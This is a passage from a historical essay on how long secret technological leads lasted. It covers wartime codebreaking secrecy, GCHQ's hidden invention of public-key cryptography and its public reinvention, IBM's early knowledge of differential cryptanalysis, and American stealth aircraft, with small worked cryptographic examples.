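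The first Colossus began work at Bletchley in early 1944. The American ENIAC became public in February 1946, and for decades most histories called it the first electronic computer. Kahn's 1974 review mentioned Colossus by name, and the British government released photographs of it in 1975, but the main technical report did not come out until 2000. Even GCHQ staff could know very little about it. The Record quotes an engineer who maintained a Colossus for a year in the 1960s without learning what it did.

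Flowers and his colleagues lost decades of recognition. The damage to British computing is less clear, because some of the people involved took their knowledge to later projects. Max Newman, who had led the design work, helped build one of the first electronic computers at Manchester University soon after the war. Other engineers had no proof that a machine with more than a thousand valves could run reliably until ENIAC ran, two years after Colossus.

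### Why this secret held so well

Ultra was easier to keep secret than sabotage because reading a radio message leaves no trace for the sender to find, and the Allies had led the Germans to blame spies and radar for their losses. Oaths and the Official Secrets Act cannot fully explain the secrecy, because they failed to protect the Special Operations Executive, Britain's wartime sabotage organisation. Its story began to appear in memoirs as soon as the war ended. Sabotage had depended on resistance groups across Europe, who had seen the operations and wanted credit for them.

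The Soviet Union had needed to repeat the work on the atomic bomb, but after 1945 nobody outside the alliance had much use for a way to read old German messages. Independent rediscovery was therefore unlikely, and it would not have exposed the secret anyway. A foreign mathematician could have shown that Enigma was breakable, as a German naval analyst did in 1944, without learning that the Allies had broken it.

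The Soviet Union, the only outside government that certainly knew about Ultra, chose to say nothing. Philby had visited one of the codebreakers' most secret offices in London, yet the memoirs he wrote in Moscow to embarrass his old service leave out Ultra. In 1945 officials had feared that historians would expose the secret by comparing German and British records, but none did. Cave Brown came closest, by searching the private papers of retired commanders, but Winterbotham published first.

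## Public-key cryptography: invented in secret, reinvented in public, 1969 to 1997

Public-key cryptography lets two people send each other secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Three men at GCHQ worked out how to do this between 1969 and 1974, and American academics reached the same results independently in 1976 and 1977. GCHQ's monopoly on a practical method therefore lasted only about three years, although it did not disclose its work until December 1997.

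### The cost of carrying keys

With all the ciphers described so far, the sender and receiver must hold the same key, so somebody has to deliver it, and that person could sell it to an enemy. Delivering keys had become very expensive by the 1960s. Clifford Cocks, one of the three GCHQ men, recalls in G-Research's *Cliff Cocks on the origins of public key cryptography* (2024) that the armed forces were giving cipher equipment to ever lower levels of command, and that staff had to deliver, guard and destroy the keys for every device. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, writes that the US government moved tons of keys around the world every day and that banks sent out vetted couriers with padlocked briefcases.

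James Ellis joined GCHQ's cipher-making branch, the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), in 1965. Like everyone else, he thought it obvious that two people could not communicate securely without some shared secret. In 1987 he wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories had changed his mind. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a telephone call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the receiver could subtract it because he knew what he had added, so the speaker needed no key.

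Ellis saw that this worked because the receiver took part in disguising the message. He wondered whether the same could be done with ordinary written ciphers, and one night in bed he found a proof that it was possible in theory. Ellis (1970), in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, set out the argument using three enormous look-up tables, which an eavesdropper may also own:

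1. The receiver picks a random number *k*, looks it up in the first table to get another number *x*, and sends *x* to the sender.
2. The sender looks up *x* and the message *p* in the second table to get *z*, and sends *z* back.
3. The receiver looks up *z* and *k* in the third table, whose entries are arranged to give *p*.

The eavesdropper has seen *x* and *z* but not *k*. Because the entries in the first two tables are in random order, the only way to work backwards is to search them. If the numbers are 100 binary digits long, the search could cover up to 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰.

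Nobody could build such tables, and Ellis did not propose to. He used them only to show that the idea contained no contradiction. GCHQ now needed a formula that behaved like the tables, easy to apply but hard to reverse without *k*. In modern terms, *x* is the public key and *k* is the private key. Singh compares the public key to an open padlock that the receiver hands out to everyone while keeping the only key.

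GCHQ's chief mathematician found no objection in principle to the scheme but could not think how to put it into practice. Cocks (2008) says in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* that mathematicians and engineers studied it several times between 1970 and 1973 without useful results.

### Cocks's method

Cocks arrived at GCHQ in 1973 after giving up a doctorate in number theory. Within about six weeks, his mentor, Nick Patterson, described Ellis's problem to him in purely mathematical terms. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he recalls working on it in his head at home that evening. He thought of using two large primes, because multiplying them is easy but recovering them from their product is hard. He says it helped that he did not know how many people had already failed.

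*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 20 November 1973) described the whole method in about a page. Below, "*a* mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing *a* by *n*. The primes below are tiny to keep the arithmetic short.

1. The receiver picks two primes, *p* = 7 and *q* = 11. Neither may divide the other minus one, and indeed 7 does not divide 10 and 11 does not divide 6. The receiver keeps both secret and sends out their product, *n* = 77.
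2. The sender's message must be a number smaller than *n*, say 2. The sender raises it to the power *n* and transmits the remainder: 2⁷⁷ mod 77 = 18.
3. The receiver finds a number *p′* for which *p* × *p′* leaves remainder 1 on division by *q* − 1. Here *p′* = 3, because 7 × 3 = 21 and 21 mod 10 = 1. In the same way *q′* = 5, because 11 × 5 = 55 and 55 mod 6 = 1.
4. The receiver calculates 18³ mod 11 = 2 and 18⁵ mod 7 = 2. The only number below 77 that leaves remainder 2 on division by both 11 and 7 is 2, which is the message.

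The sender can find the remainder without writing out 2⁷⁷, which has 24 digits. Repeated squaring shows that 2⁴, 2⁸ and 2⁶⁴ leave remainders of 16, 25 and 16 when divided by 77. Since 77 = 1 + 4 + 8 + 64, the sender multiplies 2 × 16 × 25 × 16 to get 12,800, which leaves a remainder of 18.

The last step works because of a theorem by Pierre de Fermat. When the successive powers of a number are divided by 11, the remainders repeat every ten steps. The sender raised the message to the power 77 and the receiver raised the result to the power 3, for a total power of 231. Since 231 is one more than a multiple of ten, the remainder is the same as for 2¹. The division by 7 works the same way, with a cycle of six steps and a total power of 385.

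An eavesdropper who knows 77 and 18 needs the two primes to find *p′* and *q′*. It is easy to factorise 77, but Cocks estimated that the work grows with the fourth root of *n*, so a 200-digit number would take about 10⁵⁰ steps. The work for the sender and receiver grows only as a small power of the number of digits. Later factorising methods are faster, but still far too slow for numbers of the size now in use.

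### How RSA differs

In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described the method that people now call RSA after their initials. It also relies on the product of two primes, but the receiver chooses the power to which the sender raises the message. The receiver picks a pair of numbers *e* and *d* for which

*e* × *d* mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 1

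and publishes *e* and *n*. With the same primes, (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 60, and *e* = 7 and *d* = 43 will do because 7 × 43 = 301. The sender computes 2⁷ mod 77 = 51, and the receiver computes 51⁴³ mod 77 = 2.

Cocks's method is the special case of RSA in which *e* equals *n*. Ellis called the differences superficial but saw some advantages in RSA. Everyone can use the same small *e*, which makes encryption quick, and the same equipment can encrypt and decrypt. Cocks's version decrypts faster because it works with the two primes separately, a technique that RSA users later adopted.

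### Williamson's key exchange

Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks who also worked at GCHQ, found a different approach. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, January 1974) describes his first method, which is like sending a box back and forth with two padlocks. The sender puts a lock on the box, the receiver adds another, the sender removes the first, and the receiver removes the second. Instead of adding locks, the sender raises the message to a secret power and the receiver raises the result to another, and each can undo only their own. The method needs three transmissions for each message.

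He then thought of a simpler method. The two sides openly agree on a prime, say 11, and a base, say 2. One side secretly chooses 3 and sends 2³ mod 11 = 8. The other secretly chooses 4 and sends 2⁴ mod 11 = 5. The first side raises the 5 it received to the power 3, and the second raises the 8 to the power 4. Modulo 11, both get 4, because both have calculated 2¹² mod 11, and they can use 4 as the key for an ordinary cipher. An eavesdropper has seen 11, 2, 8 and 5. The obvious way to find the key is to work out which power of 2 gives 8 mod 11, and for very large numbers nobody has published a quick way to do that on an ordinary computer.

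Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published this method in November 1976. Ellis says theirs was identical to Williamson's, apart from a restriction to prime numbers.

### The gaps between secret and public discovery

| GCHQ result | Date | Public counterpart | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis's argument that no shared secret is needed | January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman's first paper | June 1976 | 6.4 years |
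| Cocks's method | 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | 4 April 1977 | 3.4 years |
| Williamson's key exchange, when he thought of it | Autumn 1974 | Diffie and Hellman's second paper | November 1976 | About 2 years |
| Williamson's key exchange, when he wrote it up | 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman's second paper | November 1976 | About 3 months |

The choice between the two dates for Williamson's key exchange makes a large difference. The earlier date comes from Cocks, speaking more than thirty years later. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976), Williamson explains that he delayed writing partly because he had come to doubt the whole theory, having no proof that his method was secure.

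The best measure for comparing this monopoly with the others is the time between the first practical method inside GCHQ and the first one outside. That was three years, from Cocks's note to Diffie and Hellman's second paper. A mathematical method works once somebody has described it correctly, even if nobody has built a machine. Ellis's lead was longer, but it concerned a question that neither side could yet answer in practice.

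GCHQ's allies knew about the work. The NSA had evidently seen the second paper before it appeared, and on 15 October 1976 Andrew Arenth of the NSA concluded in a memorandum that "Non-Secret Encryption is a 'SECRET' no longer". Bomgardner writes in *Non-Secret Encryption* that Ellis had read the first paper that summer and judged, in a classified note in July, that its authors had little idea how to make their scheme work. They found a way within about a month.

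### Who did what

Some official summaries confuse the three men's roles or dates. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, a page marking their 2021 entry into the agency's Hall of Honor, credits Ellis with the factoring method of 1973. ETHW's *Invention of Public-key Cryptography*, a proposal for a commemorative plaque, dates Cocks's solution to 1974 and Williamson's to 1975. Ellis wrote that his number theory was too weak for him to look for practical methods. He also complained that people often credited him with the key exchange, which he insisted was Williamson's.

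When GCHQ first released the papers, historians had some reason to be careful with them. The journalist Duncan Campbell (1999), in *Going to war over prime numbers*, reported that CESG had put retyped versions on its website and would not supply the originals, so nobody could check the wording and dates. Better evidence has come out since. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports that GCHQ's director published two of Ellis's papers from 1970 to accompany a speech at MIT, and a scan of Ellis's report with its "SECRET" markings is now available. Arenth's memorandum independently dates Williamson's first method to 1974, and Williamson's paper on that method cites Cocks's note of the previous November.

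Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA, claimed that the agency had discovered public-key cryptography first. According to the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, quoted in CSL's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Inman said the NSA was a decade ahead of Diffie and Hellman but offered no evidence. In Campbell's version, Inman said the NSA had the technique in the early 1970s, which could have been true because Britain had shared its results. Without documentary evidence, there is little reason to credit the NSA with a separate discovery.

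### How the outsiders got there

Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work. UC Irvine's *History of Public-Key Cryptography* (2000) reproduces two newspaper articles from 1997 that describe how they arrived at the same idea. Diffie had been thinking about keys since 1965, when someone told him, wrongly, that the NSA encrypted the telephones inside its own building. He disliked the usual arrangement, in which a central office issues keys and everyone has to trust it. In 1974 he was travelling around the United States looking for people who would discuss cryptography when he made a half-hour appointment with Hellman, and they talked until nearly midnight.

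A graduate student at Berkeley, Peter Blattman, later told Diffie that another student, Ralph Merkle, was looking for a way for strangers to communicate securely. Diffie persuaded Blattman that this was impossible, but then went back to thinking about the problem. Meanwhile, Hellman asked colleagues for calculations that were easy to do but hard to reverse, and the mathematician John Gill suggested raising numbers to powers and keeping the remainders after division.

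Both groups started with the problem that distributing keys was costly or risky, then looked for a mathematical operation that was hard to reverse. Number theory offers only a few simple ones, so their choosing the same two is not very surprising. The outsiders were otherwise at a disadvantage. Hellman said they had worked "in a vacuum" and would have gained a lot from thirty years of classified literature.

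### Whether GCHQ missed the significance

Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, accepts that GCHQ discovered the mathematics first but concludes that it never understood what it had found. He argues that an army is a fixed hierarchy whose soldiers seldom need to talk securely to strangers, so the British did not see the method as a way to manage keys. That last point is wrong, because the cost of managing keys was the reason for the research, and Ellis's 1970 report described the remote setting of keys as a "very profitable" use.

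Diffie made a similar judgement after meeting Ellis. He said that within an hour Ellis had told him, "You did much more with this than we did." Ellis described a meeting with Diffie in a classified memorandum of September 1982, but recorded no such admission. He wrote that Diffie took him to a pub in Cheltenham and suddenly asked how he had invented non-secret encryption. Ellis answered, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" The remark Diffie remembered would have broken secrecy rules, so Ellis had good reason to leave it out of a memorandum to his employer.

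Cocks thinks GCHQ was right not to build anything. He says it considered the matter very seriously and decided, "quite correctly at the time", that the equipment would cost too much, when the whole purpose was to save money. The method would have needed special hardware and would still have been very slow. Williamson estimated in 1976 that two minicomputers would take about five minutes to agree on a key, but he believed existing technology could cope, especially with purpose-built circuits. Slowness alone was probably not decisive, since five minutes is not long to wait for a key that replaces a courier.

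A more serious obstacle was impersonation. An enemy on the line between two people could exchange numbers with each of them, and both would then share a key with the enemy while believing they shared it with each other. Cocks lists this worry among CESG's reasons for hesitating. An internal NSA history of 1981 raises the same objection and adds that keys would have to be about 1,000 binary digits long, that one wrongly received digit would ruin a message, and that every user would still have to guard a secret. The writer was "not yet prepared to accept" the method as the wave of the future, though he thought it promising for sending ordinary keys to small groups.

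The outsiders' timetable supports Cocks. They understood the idea's importance and publicized it, yet experimental hardware appeared only around 1980 and commercial products around 1985. GCHQ could perhaps have had a system a few years earlier at great expense. But the state of electronics does not excuse GCHQ's failure to develop the theory further. Williamson wrote in 1976 that he lacked the background to follow published work on the difficulty of computation, which he rightly thought was relevant to his problem. Duncan Campbell points out that an academic in Williamson's position could have asked the best experts in the world.

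### Digital signatures and other additions

The outsiders' most important addition was the digital signature, which proves who sent a message. Diffie and Hellman proposed the idea in 1976, and RSA made it practical. With the RSA numbers used above, the owner of the private key signs the message 2 by calculating 2⁴³ mod 77 = 30. Anyone can then use the public number 7 to calculate 30⁷ mod 77 = 2, which recovers the message and shows that the signer knew the private number 43. Forging a signature is as hard as decrypting someone else's message.

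This also deals with impersonation, because a trusted office can sign everyone's public key. Users then need a reliable copy of only that office's key to check all the others. Cocks's method, a special case of RSA, would also have allowed signatures, but the GCHQ papers do not propose them. According to Cocks, Diffie and Hellman's first paper showed Ellis how to solve the authentication problem.

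Signatures soon had military uses. By 1986, American instruments around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan were using RSA to help check compliance with arms control treaties. Campbell reports that a leading designer of these systems first heard of signatures from *Scientific American* and started work immediately. Earlier secrecy had kept the underlying idea from engineers on GCHQ's own side who could have used it.

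Publication also attracted people who tried to break the new methods. Merkle and Hellman invented another public-key system, one GCHQ had not thought of, based on the difficulty of finding which numbers from a list add up to a given total. Shamir broke it in 1982. Others found that careless use of RSA, such as choosing very small exponents without enough random padding, could reveal messages. By the mid-1980s academics had begun to prove exactly which mathematical problem an attacker would have to solve to break a given system, the kind of assurance Williamson had wanted.

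### Silence until 1997

After 1976, GCHQ's only remaining secret about public-key cryptography was that it had invented it first. Ellis wrote in his 1987 history that most scientists want to publish first, but that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. He thought agencies should reveal such work only for the historical record, once they are sure that secrecy has no further benefit.

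*UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (Gutmann, 1997) quotes CESG's explanation that it commissioned this history shortly after Ellis retired and decided "on balance" to keep it internal. Singh says GCHQ was about to go public in 1987 when Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, published *Spycatcher*, a memoir that embarrassed the government and made officials more cautious.

GCHQ had more reasons to disclose the work in the 1990s. From 1994 CESG was responsible for protecting communications across the whole British government, which made it more visible and gave it a reason to advertise its expertise. Academics had also heard rumours and kept asking Cocks about them. In December 1997 he was due to present a new result on public-key cryptography at a conference in Cirencester, where he would certainly be asked again, so GCHQ released the history written by Ellis, who had died on 25 November.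 Accounts date the release between 1 and 18 December, but Gutmann was already quoting the web page on the 16th.

GCHQ's work therefore stayed secret for 24 years after Cocks's note, and the secrecy protected an exclusive capability for three of those years. Patents do not explain the other 21 years of secrecy. GCHQ debated whether to apply for a patent, but Williamson said that Britain did not then allow patents on mathematical equations.

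### A longer lead: differential cryptanalysis

In another part of cryptography, insiders stayed ahead of academics for about sixteen years. IBM and the NSA knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a way of finding a cipher's key by comparing how it scrambles pairs of similar messages. Outsiders published the technique around 1990.

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. The cipher that IBM designed became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which the American government adopted in 1977 for unclassified information. DES scrambles data in 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit key, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 7 × 10¹⁶. In each of sixteen rounds, it combines half of the block with part of the key and passes the result through eight small look-up tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four.

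DES combines message and key by writing 0 where two digits match and 1 where they differ, an operation with the symbol ⊕. If *a* and *b* are parts of two messages and *k* is part of the key, then

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The key has cancelled out, just as the pad did when the Venona codebreakers subtracted one telegram from another. An attacker who chooses two messages therefore knows the difference between the two inputs to an S-box without knowing the key.

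The attacker also needs to predict the difference between the two outputs. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an example from one S-box, where 32 pairs of inputs differ by 110100. If all sixteen possible output differences were equally common, each would occur for two of the pairs, but 0010 occurs for eight. A guess of 0010 is therefore right a quarter of the time. The attacker combines such guesses across successive rounds and has the target's machine encrypt many pairs of messages. When a pair produces the predicted final difference, the intermediate guesses were probably right too, and the attacker can use them to work out digits of the key.

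Don Coppersmith was one of the designers, and he explains how they prepared for this. No output difference may occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, and the wiring between rounds forces an attacker to make correct guesses about many S-boxes. The attacker's best pattern involves three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round, and succeeds each time with probability

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234

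An attack on the full cipher has to get through six such rounds, and about one attempt in 1.6 × 10¹⁴ succeeds. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the S in RSA, estimated that their attack would need roughly that many chosen messages. Coppersmith considers it infeasible to make a target encrypt so many.

IBM published DES but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the NSA, it decided that publishing them would reveal a technique that worked against many other ciphers and would reduce the United States' advantage over other countries. Academics suspected that the silence hid a deliberate weakness. The NSA history of 1981 says that the agency knew no way to break DES except by trying every key, but its author would not have told an outsider whether it could break DES, because either answer would help opponents judge the agency's abilities.

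Parts of differential cryptanalysis appeared in public in 1988, when Bert den Boer broke a short version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher newer than DES. The following year Shamir demonstrated an attack on an eight-round version of DES without explaining it. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) then described the technique in full. Coppersmith later told Biham and Shamir that IBM had known it since 1974. The lead was at least sixteen years, and could be longer because nobody has said when the NSA first learned of the method.

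### Why this took outsiders longer

Anyone who had to deliver keys could understand the problem Diffie set out to solve, and a solution was easy to recognise once he had it. A new method of attack is harder to notice because researchers have to try it on a cipher that is vulnerable to it. The cipher that academics studied most was DES, which IBM had designed to resist differential cryptanalysis, so a researcher who tried comparing pairs of messages would have seen little sign that the method worked on the full version. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) says that FEAL prompted the first version of their attack. It also reports that almost any change to the structure of DES made the cipher much weaker.

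But the strength of DES cannot be the whole explanation. From 1977 anyone could have practised on a version with fewer rounds, and Biham and Shamir's method broke the eight-round version in two minutes on a personal computer. In 1985 David Chaum and Jan-Hendrik Evertse had only halved the work of searching for the key of a slightly modified seven-round version. Part of the explanation is that few people outside government worked on breaking ciphers. The NSA had a near-monopoly on cryptography as a whole until about 1970, and some of Hellman's colleagues thought of the subject as "born classified", like the atomic bomb.

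The NSA worried more about academic codebreaking than about academic ciphers, because foreign governments might learn from it how to protect their messages better. The agency had little power to prevent this. Many of the officials who awarded research grants came from universities and sympathised with the academics. Markoff (1989) reports in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* that when the agency asked Xerox to restrict a paper on encryption, a consultant who had obtained a copy sent it to more than 8,000 sites.

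By 1994 an outsider, Mitsuru Matsui, had found an attack on DES that IBM's designers had not planned for. The attack, linear cryptanalysis, needs about a tenth as much text as differential cryptanalysis and does not require the attacker to choose the messages. Coppersmith wrote that one of the original design rules happened to help against it, but that as far as he could remember, the team had not used a stronger rule that would have helped more. He refused to tell Biham and Shamir whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack his team had known.

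## Stealth aircraft, from 1975 to the first foreign rivals

A stealth aircraft's shape and materials send very little of a radar's signal back to the radar. The United States flew the first stealth aircraft in December 1977 and announced in 1980 that it had the technology, but no other country flew a comparable aircraft until 2010. Outsiders had needed only the right idea to end GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography. By contrast, the Soviet Union never built a stealth aircraft, even though a Soviet physicist had published an essential part of the theory before the American programme began.

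### How an aircraft hides from radar

A radar sends out pulses of radio energy and detects their echoes. An aircraft's *radar cross-section* measures how large it appears to the radar, which can be very different from its actual size.

Echoes weaken quickly with distance. At twice the distance, a pulse has spread over four times the area, so the aircraft intercepts only a quarter as much energy. The echo spreads in the same way on its return, so the radar receives a quarter of that quarter, or one-sixteenth. In general,

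echo strength ∝ σ / R⁴

where σ is the radar cross-section and R is the distance. A radar needs some minimum echo to detect anything, so its maximum range against an aircraft is proportional to the fourth root of σ. Halving the cross-section shortens that range by only 16 per cent.

In 1974 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, set out to cut the distance at which Soviet radars could detect American aircraft by a factor of ten. Detection distance varies with the fourth root of an aircraft's radar cross-section, so the cross-section had to be 10,000 times smaller, as CSET explains. A radar that could detect an ordinary bomber at 200 kilometres would detect the new aircraft only at 20, and a pilot could fly through the gaps between radars. The B-2 stealth bomber is about the same size as the older B-52, but CSIS's *Stealth Aircraft 101* (2017) puts its cross-section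 at a thousandth of the B-52's. A radar would therefore have to be 5.6 times closer to detect the B-2 than to detect the B-52.

Shape does more than materials to reduce an aircraft's radar echo. A flat metal panel reflects a radar pulse much as a mirror reflects light. If it faces the radar, it returns a strong echo, and if it slopes away, most of the energy goes elsewhere. Lockheed built the outside of the F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, from flat panels because the computers of the 1970s could calculate and add up the echoes from flat panels but not from complicated curves. Later aircraft, such as Northrop's B-2, have smooth curves, which help them fly better.

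Designers also have to hide the parts that reflect radar most strongly. They put the engine's fan blades behind a curved duct or a screen, and carry bombs inside the aircraft because weapons hanging under the wings would undo the benefit of its shape. Special coatings and structural materials absorb some of the remaining energy. Radar can still detect the aircraft. Most designs work best against the frequencies that armed forces commonly use to find aircraft and guide missiles. Radars with longer waves can detect some stealth aircraft more easily, but give less accurate positions.

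### A Soviet theory in American hands

When an aircraft's panels slope away from the radar, much of the remaining echo comes from the edges where they meet. Existing theory worked well for broad surfaces but was poor at predicting the echo from edges. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, worked out how to calculate their contribution. He published the method openly in 1962 as *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*.

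The US Air Force translated Ufimtsev's work in 1971, and Denys Overholser came across the translation at the Skunk Works, Lockheed's division for secret aircraft. Ben Rich, who ran the division, recalls in his memoir that Overholser told him Ufimtsev had shown how to calculate the radar cross-section of a wing's surface and of its edge, then combine them to get an accurate total (quoted in Greenspun, *History of Stealth Aircraft*, 2016). Overholser's computer program, Echo 1, could then predict the cross-section of an aircraft made of flat panels, so engineers could compare shapes before building models. Rich describes this as a Lockheed discovery, but CSET says the Lockheed and Northrop teams both recognised Ufimtsev's theory as a breakthrough, Northrop's especially.

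The Soviet Union showed little interest in the work, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Two Decades of Stealth* (2001). Soviet censors allowed it into print, so presumably they saw no weapon in it, and no one in the United States did either for about a decade. The theory could predict the radar echo from a shape, but an aircraft of that shape still had to fly. Lockheed's first design was so unpromising that people nicknamed it the "Hopeless Diamond", and Kelly Johnson, who had founded the Skunk Works, thought it would never fly. It could fly only because a computer constantly corrected the controls, using methods that NASA and the Air Force had been developing for more than a decade. The Soviet Union also had less need of such an aircraft, because stealth was meant to defeat Soviet radars and missiles.

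### From Have Blue to the Gulf War

The American stealth programme began at the lowest level of classification. By 1975, within a year of the first studies, the Soviets had learned of it from the American trade press. The Pentagon moved it to the highest level of secrecy in 1976. Lockheed's demonstrator, Have Blue, flew at the end of 1977 and had a radar cross-section about the size of a ball bearing.

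On 22 August 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that stealth existed but withheld the details. The F-117 first flew on 18 June 1981 and entered service in 1983. Its pilots lived at a remote base in Nevada and trained at night. The United States did not tell even Britain about it until late 1985. Brown's successor, Caspar Weinberger, would not let the Air Force use it in the invasion of Grenada in 1983 or the raid on Libya in 1986, to avoid alerting the Soviet Union. The Pentagon acknowledged the F-117 in November 1988 because it was about to start flying by day, when people would have seen it. William Perry, then in charge of Pentagon research, had predicted in 1977 that the secret would be out within two years.

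The F-117 first dropped bombs in Panama in 1989, but it became famous in the Gulf War. On the night of 17 January 1991, seven F-117s reached Baghdad without Iraq's strong air defences detecting them. F-117s kept attacking the most heavily defended targets, and Iraq did not shoot down any of the aircraft.

In March 1999 a Serbian missile crew shot down an F-117 near Belgrade. Air Force officials told the magazine that NATO's rules had made its route predictable and that spies near its base in Italy had reported aircraft taking off. They also thought the aircraft had briefly appeared on radar when it opened its bomb doors, close to a missile battery missing from their maps. The officials had an obvious interest in not blaming stealth itself, but F-117s had by then flown hundreds of missions against strong defences and this was the only one lost. Russian and Chinese specialists later examined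 the wreckage.

### Eleven years or more than thirty

How long the American advantage lasted depends on which dates one chooses:

| From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First American studies, 1974 | Soviets learn of the programme, 1975 | About 1 year |
| Have Blue flies, December 1977 | United States admits that stealth exists, August 1980 | Under 3 years |
| Have Blue flies, December 1977 | United States acknowledges the F-117, November 1988 | 11 years |
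| Have Blue flies, December 1977 | Russia's T-50 flies, January 2010 | 32 years |
| Have Blue flies, December 1977 | China's J-20 flies, January 2011 | 33 years |
| F-117 enters service, 1983 | J-20 enters service, 2017 | About 34 years |
| F-117 enters service, 1983 | Russia's Su-57 enters service, 2020 | About 37 years |

For eleven years, the public did not know about a particular aircraft. The Soviet government had known of the programme since before Have Blue flew, so keeping its existence secret gave the United States almost no protection against its main rival.

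The 32-year figure is the best comparison with the atomic monopoly's four years, since both run from one country's first working demonstration to another's. Anyone who doubts that the T-50, the prototype of the Su-57, was stealthy enough to count can use the J-20 instead, which gives 33 years, or argue that the monopoly has not ended. The result also depends on the type of aircraft. The F-22, the first fighter to combine stealth with sustained supersonic flight, entered service in 2005, 12 years before the J-20. The B-2 first flew in 1989, and China had not yet fielded its planned equivalent, the H-20, by June 2025.

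The J-20 arrived earlier than American officials had expected. In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates forecast that a Chinese stealth fighter would not appear much before 2020, and he used this forecast to argue for stopping F-22 production at 187 aircraft. The J-20 first flew in January 2011, while Gates was visiting China. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Here Comes Adversary Stealth* (2012) quotes General Herbert Carlisle, who commanded American air forces in the Pacific, as saying that a 30-year lead "will not occur again".

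### Why the lead outlived the secret

For most of those three decades, neither rival was trying very hard to build a stealth aircraft. Soviet strategists understood the importance of stealth early, but the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and Russia then had little money for new aircraft. China spent about $23 billion on its armed forces in 1991 and ten times as much in 2017. American intelligence officials have dated the start of China's J-20 program to the mid-1990s, while other accounts date it to the late 1990s or 2006. If China began in the late 1990s, it started about 20 years into the 33 years and took about 13 more to fly a prototype.

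The Americans had gone from their first studies to Have Blue in three years, compared with those 13, but they had been preparing for much longer. From the 1950s the Air Force paid for university research on how radar waves scatter, and it built a test range in New Mexico that could measure extremely faint echoes. Engineers needed practice as well as equipment, because small differences in how they set up a test could produce large differences in the results. By the early 1970s Lockheed and Northrop had their own experts and computer programs for predicting echoes.

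Manufacturing was just as difficult. Three loose screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface are enough to spoil an aircraft's stealth. The absorbing materials changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. On early F-117s, maintenance crews applied these materials by hand and smoothed putty over the gaps before each mission, a process they called "buttering". Both companies kept designers and production workers in the same buildings so the workers could tell the designers which parts they could not make.

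Much of this was tacit knowledge. Johnson said that even with the blueprints of the SR-71, an earlier Lockheed spy plane, the Soviets could not have built it because they did not know how to cut, shape and weld titanium. Groves had made a similar claim about the atomic bomb and was badly wrong, but the bomb was easier to copy. Soviet engineers needed to make one device that worked once, from a design whose main features fitted on a few pages. A stealth fighter has to work on every flight, and a small fault in its surface can make it visible to enemy radar.

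### The argument that weapons have become harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, turn such observations into a general theory. They argue that a country that is behind can save time and money by copying the leader only if its industry is advanced enough to use a foreign design and the knowledge behind the design can spread. They are responding to political scientists' common assumption that copying saves time and money.

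Both conditions used to be easier to meet. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce needed only about a year to go from making cars to delivering a good aircraft engine. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used 1,000 lines of computer code, the F-22 used 1.7 million, and the newer F-35 used 5.6 million. Each extra part can interfere with others, and engineers find many of these problems only by building and testing. Thousands of people each remember some of the solutions, and none of them knows the whole aircraft.

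Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. The United States could not reproduce a material code-named Fogbank, used in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. It needed ten years and more than $90 million to make it again. In 2017 the Air Force estimated that restarting F-22 production, which had stopped only six years earlier, would cost $10 billion. Building an aircraft also depends on a working industry, and some of the money would have gone to replacing tools and suppliers rather than recovering lost knowledge.

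The Gillis test the theory by comparing two cases. Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all others obsolete, in 1906. Germany was building comparable ships within three to five years, although its admirals had ignored early reports about the design. China, by contrast, had foreign investment, Russian help and stolen data, but after 20 years its J-20 was still inferior to the F-22.

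These cases have different endpoints, because Germany only had to produce a comparable ship, while China had to equal the F-22 in every respect. Measured from the F-22's entry into service to that of its Chinese counterpart, the delay is 12 years, still much longer than Germany's. A more serious problem is that Germany started from a stronger position. By 1906 it had been building modern battleships for more than a decade and had some of the best armour steel in the world, whereas China's experience of making combat aircraft was mostly limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. China might have taken a long time to catch up even if aircraft had not become more complicated.

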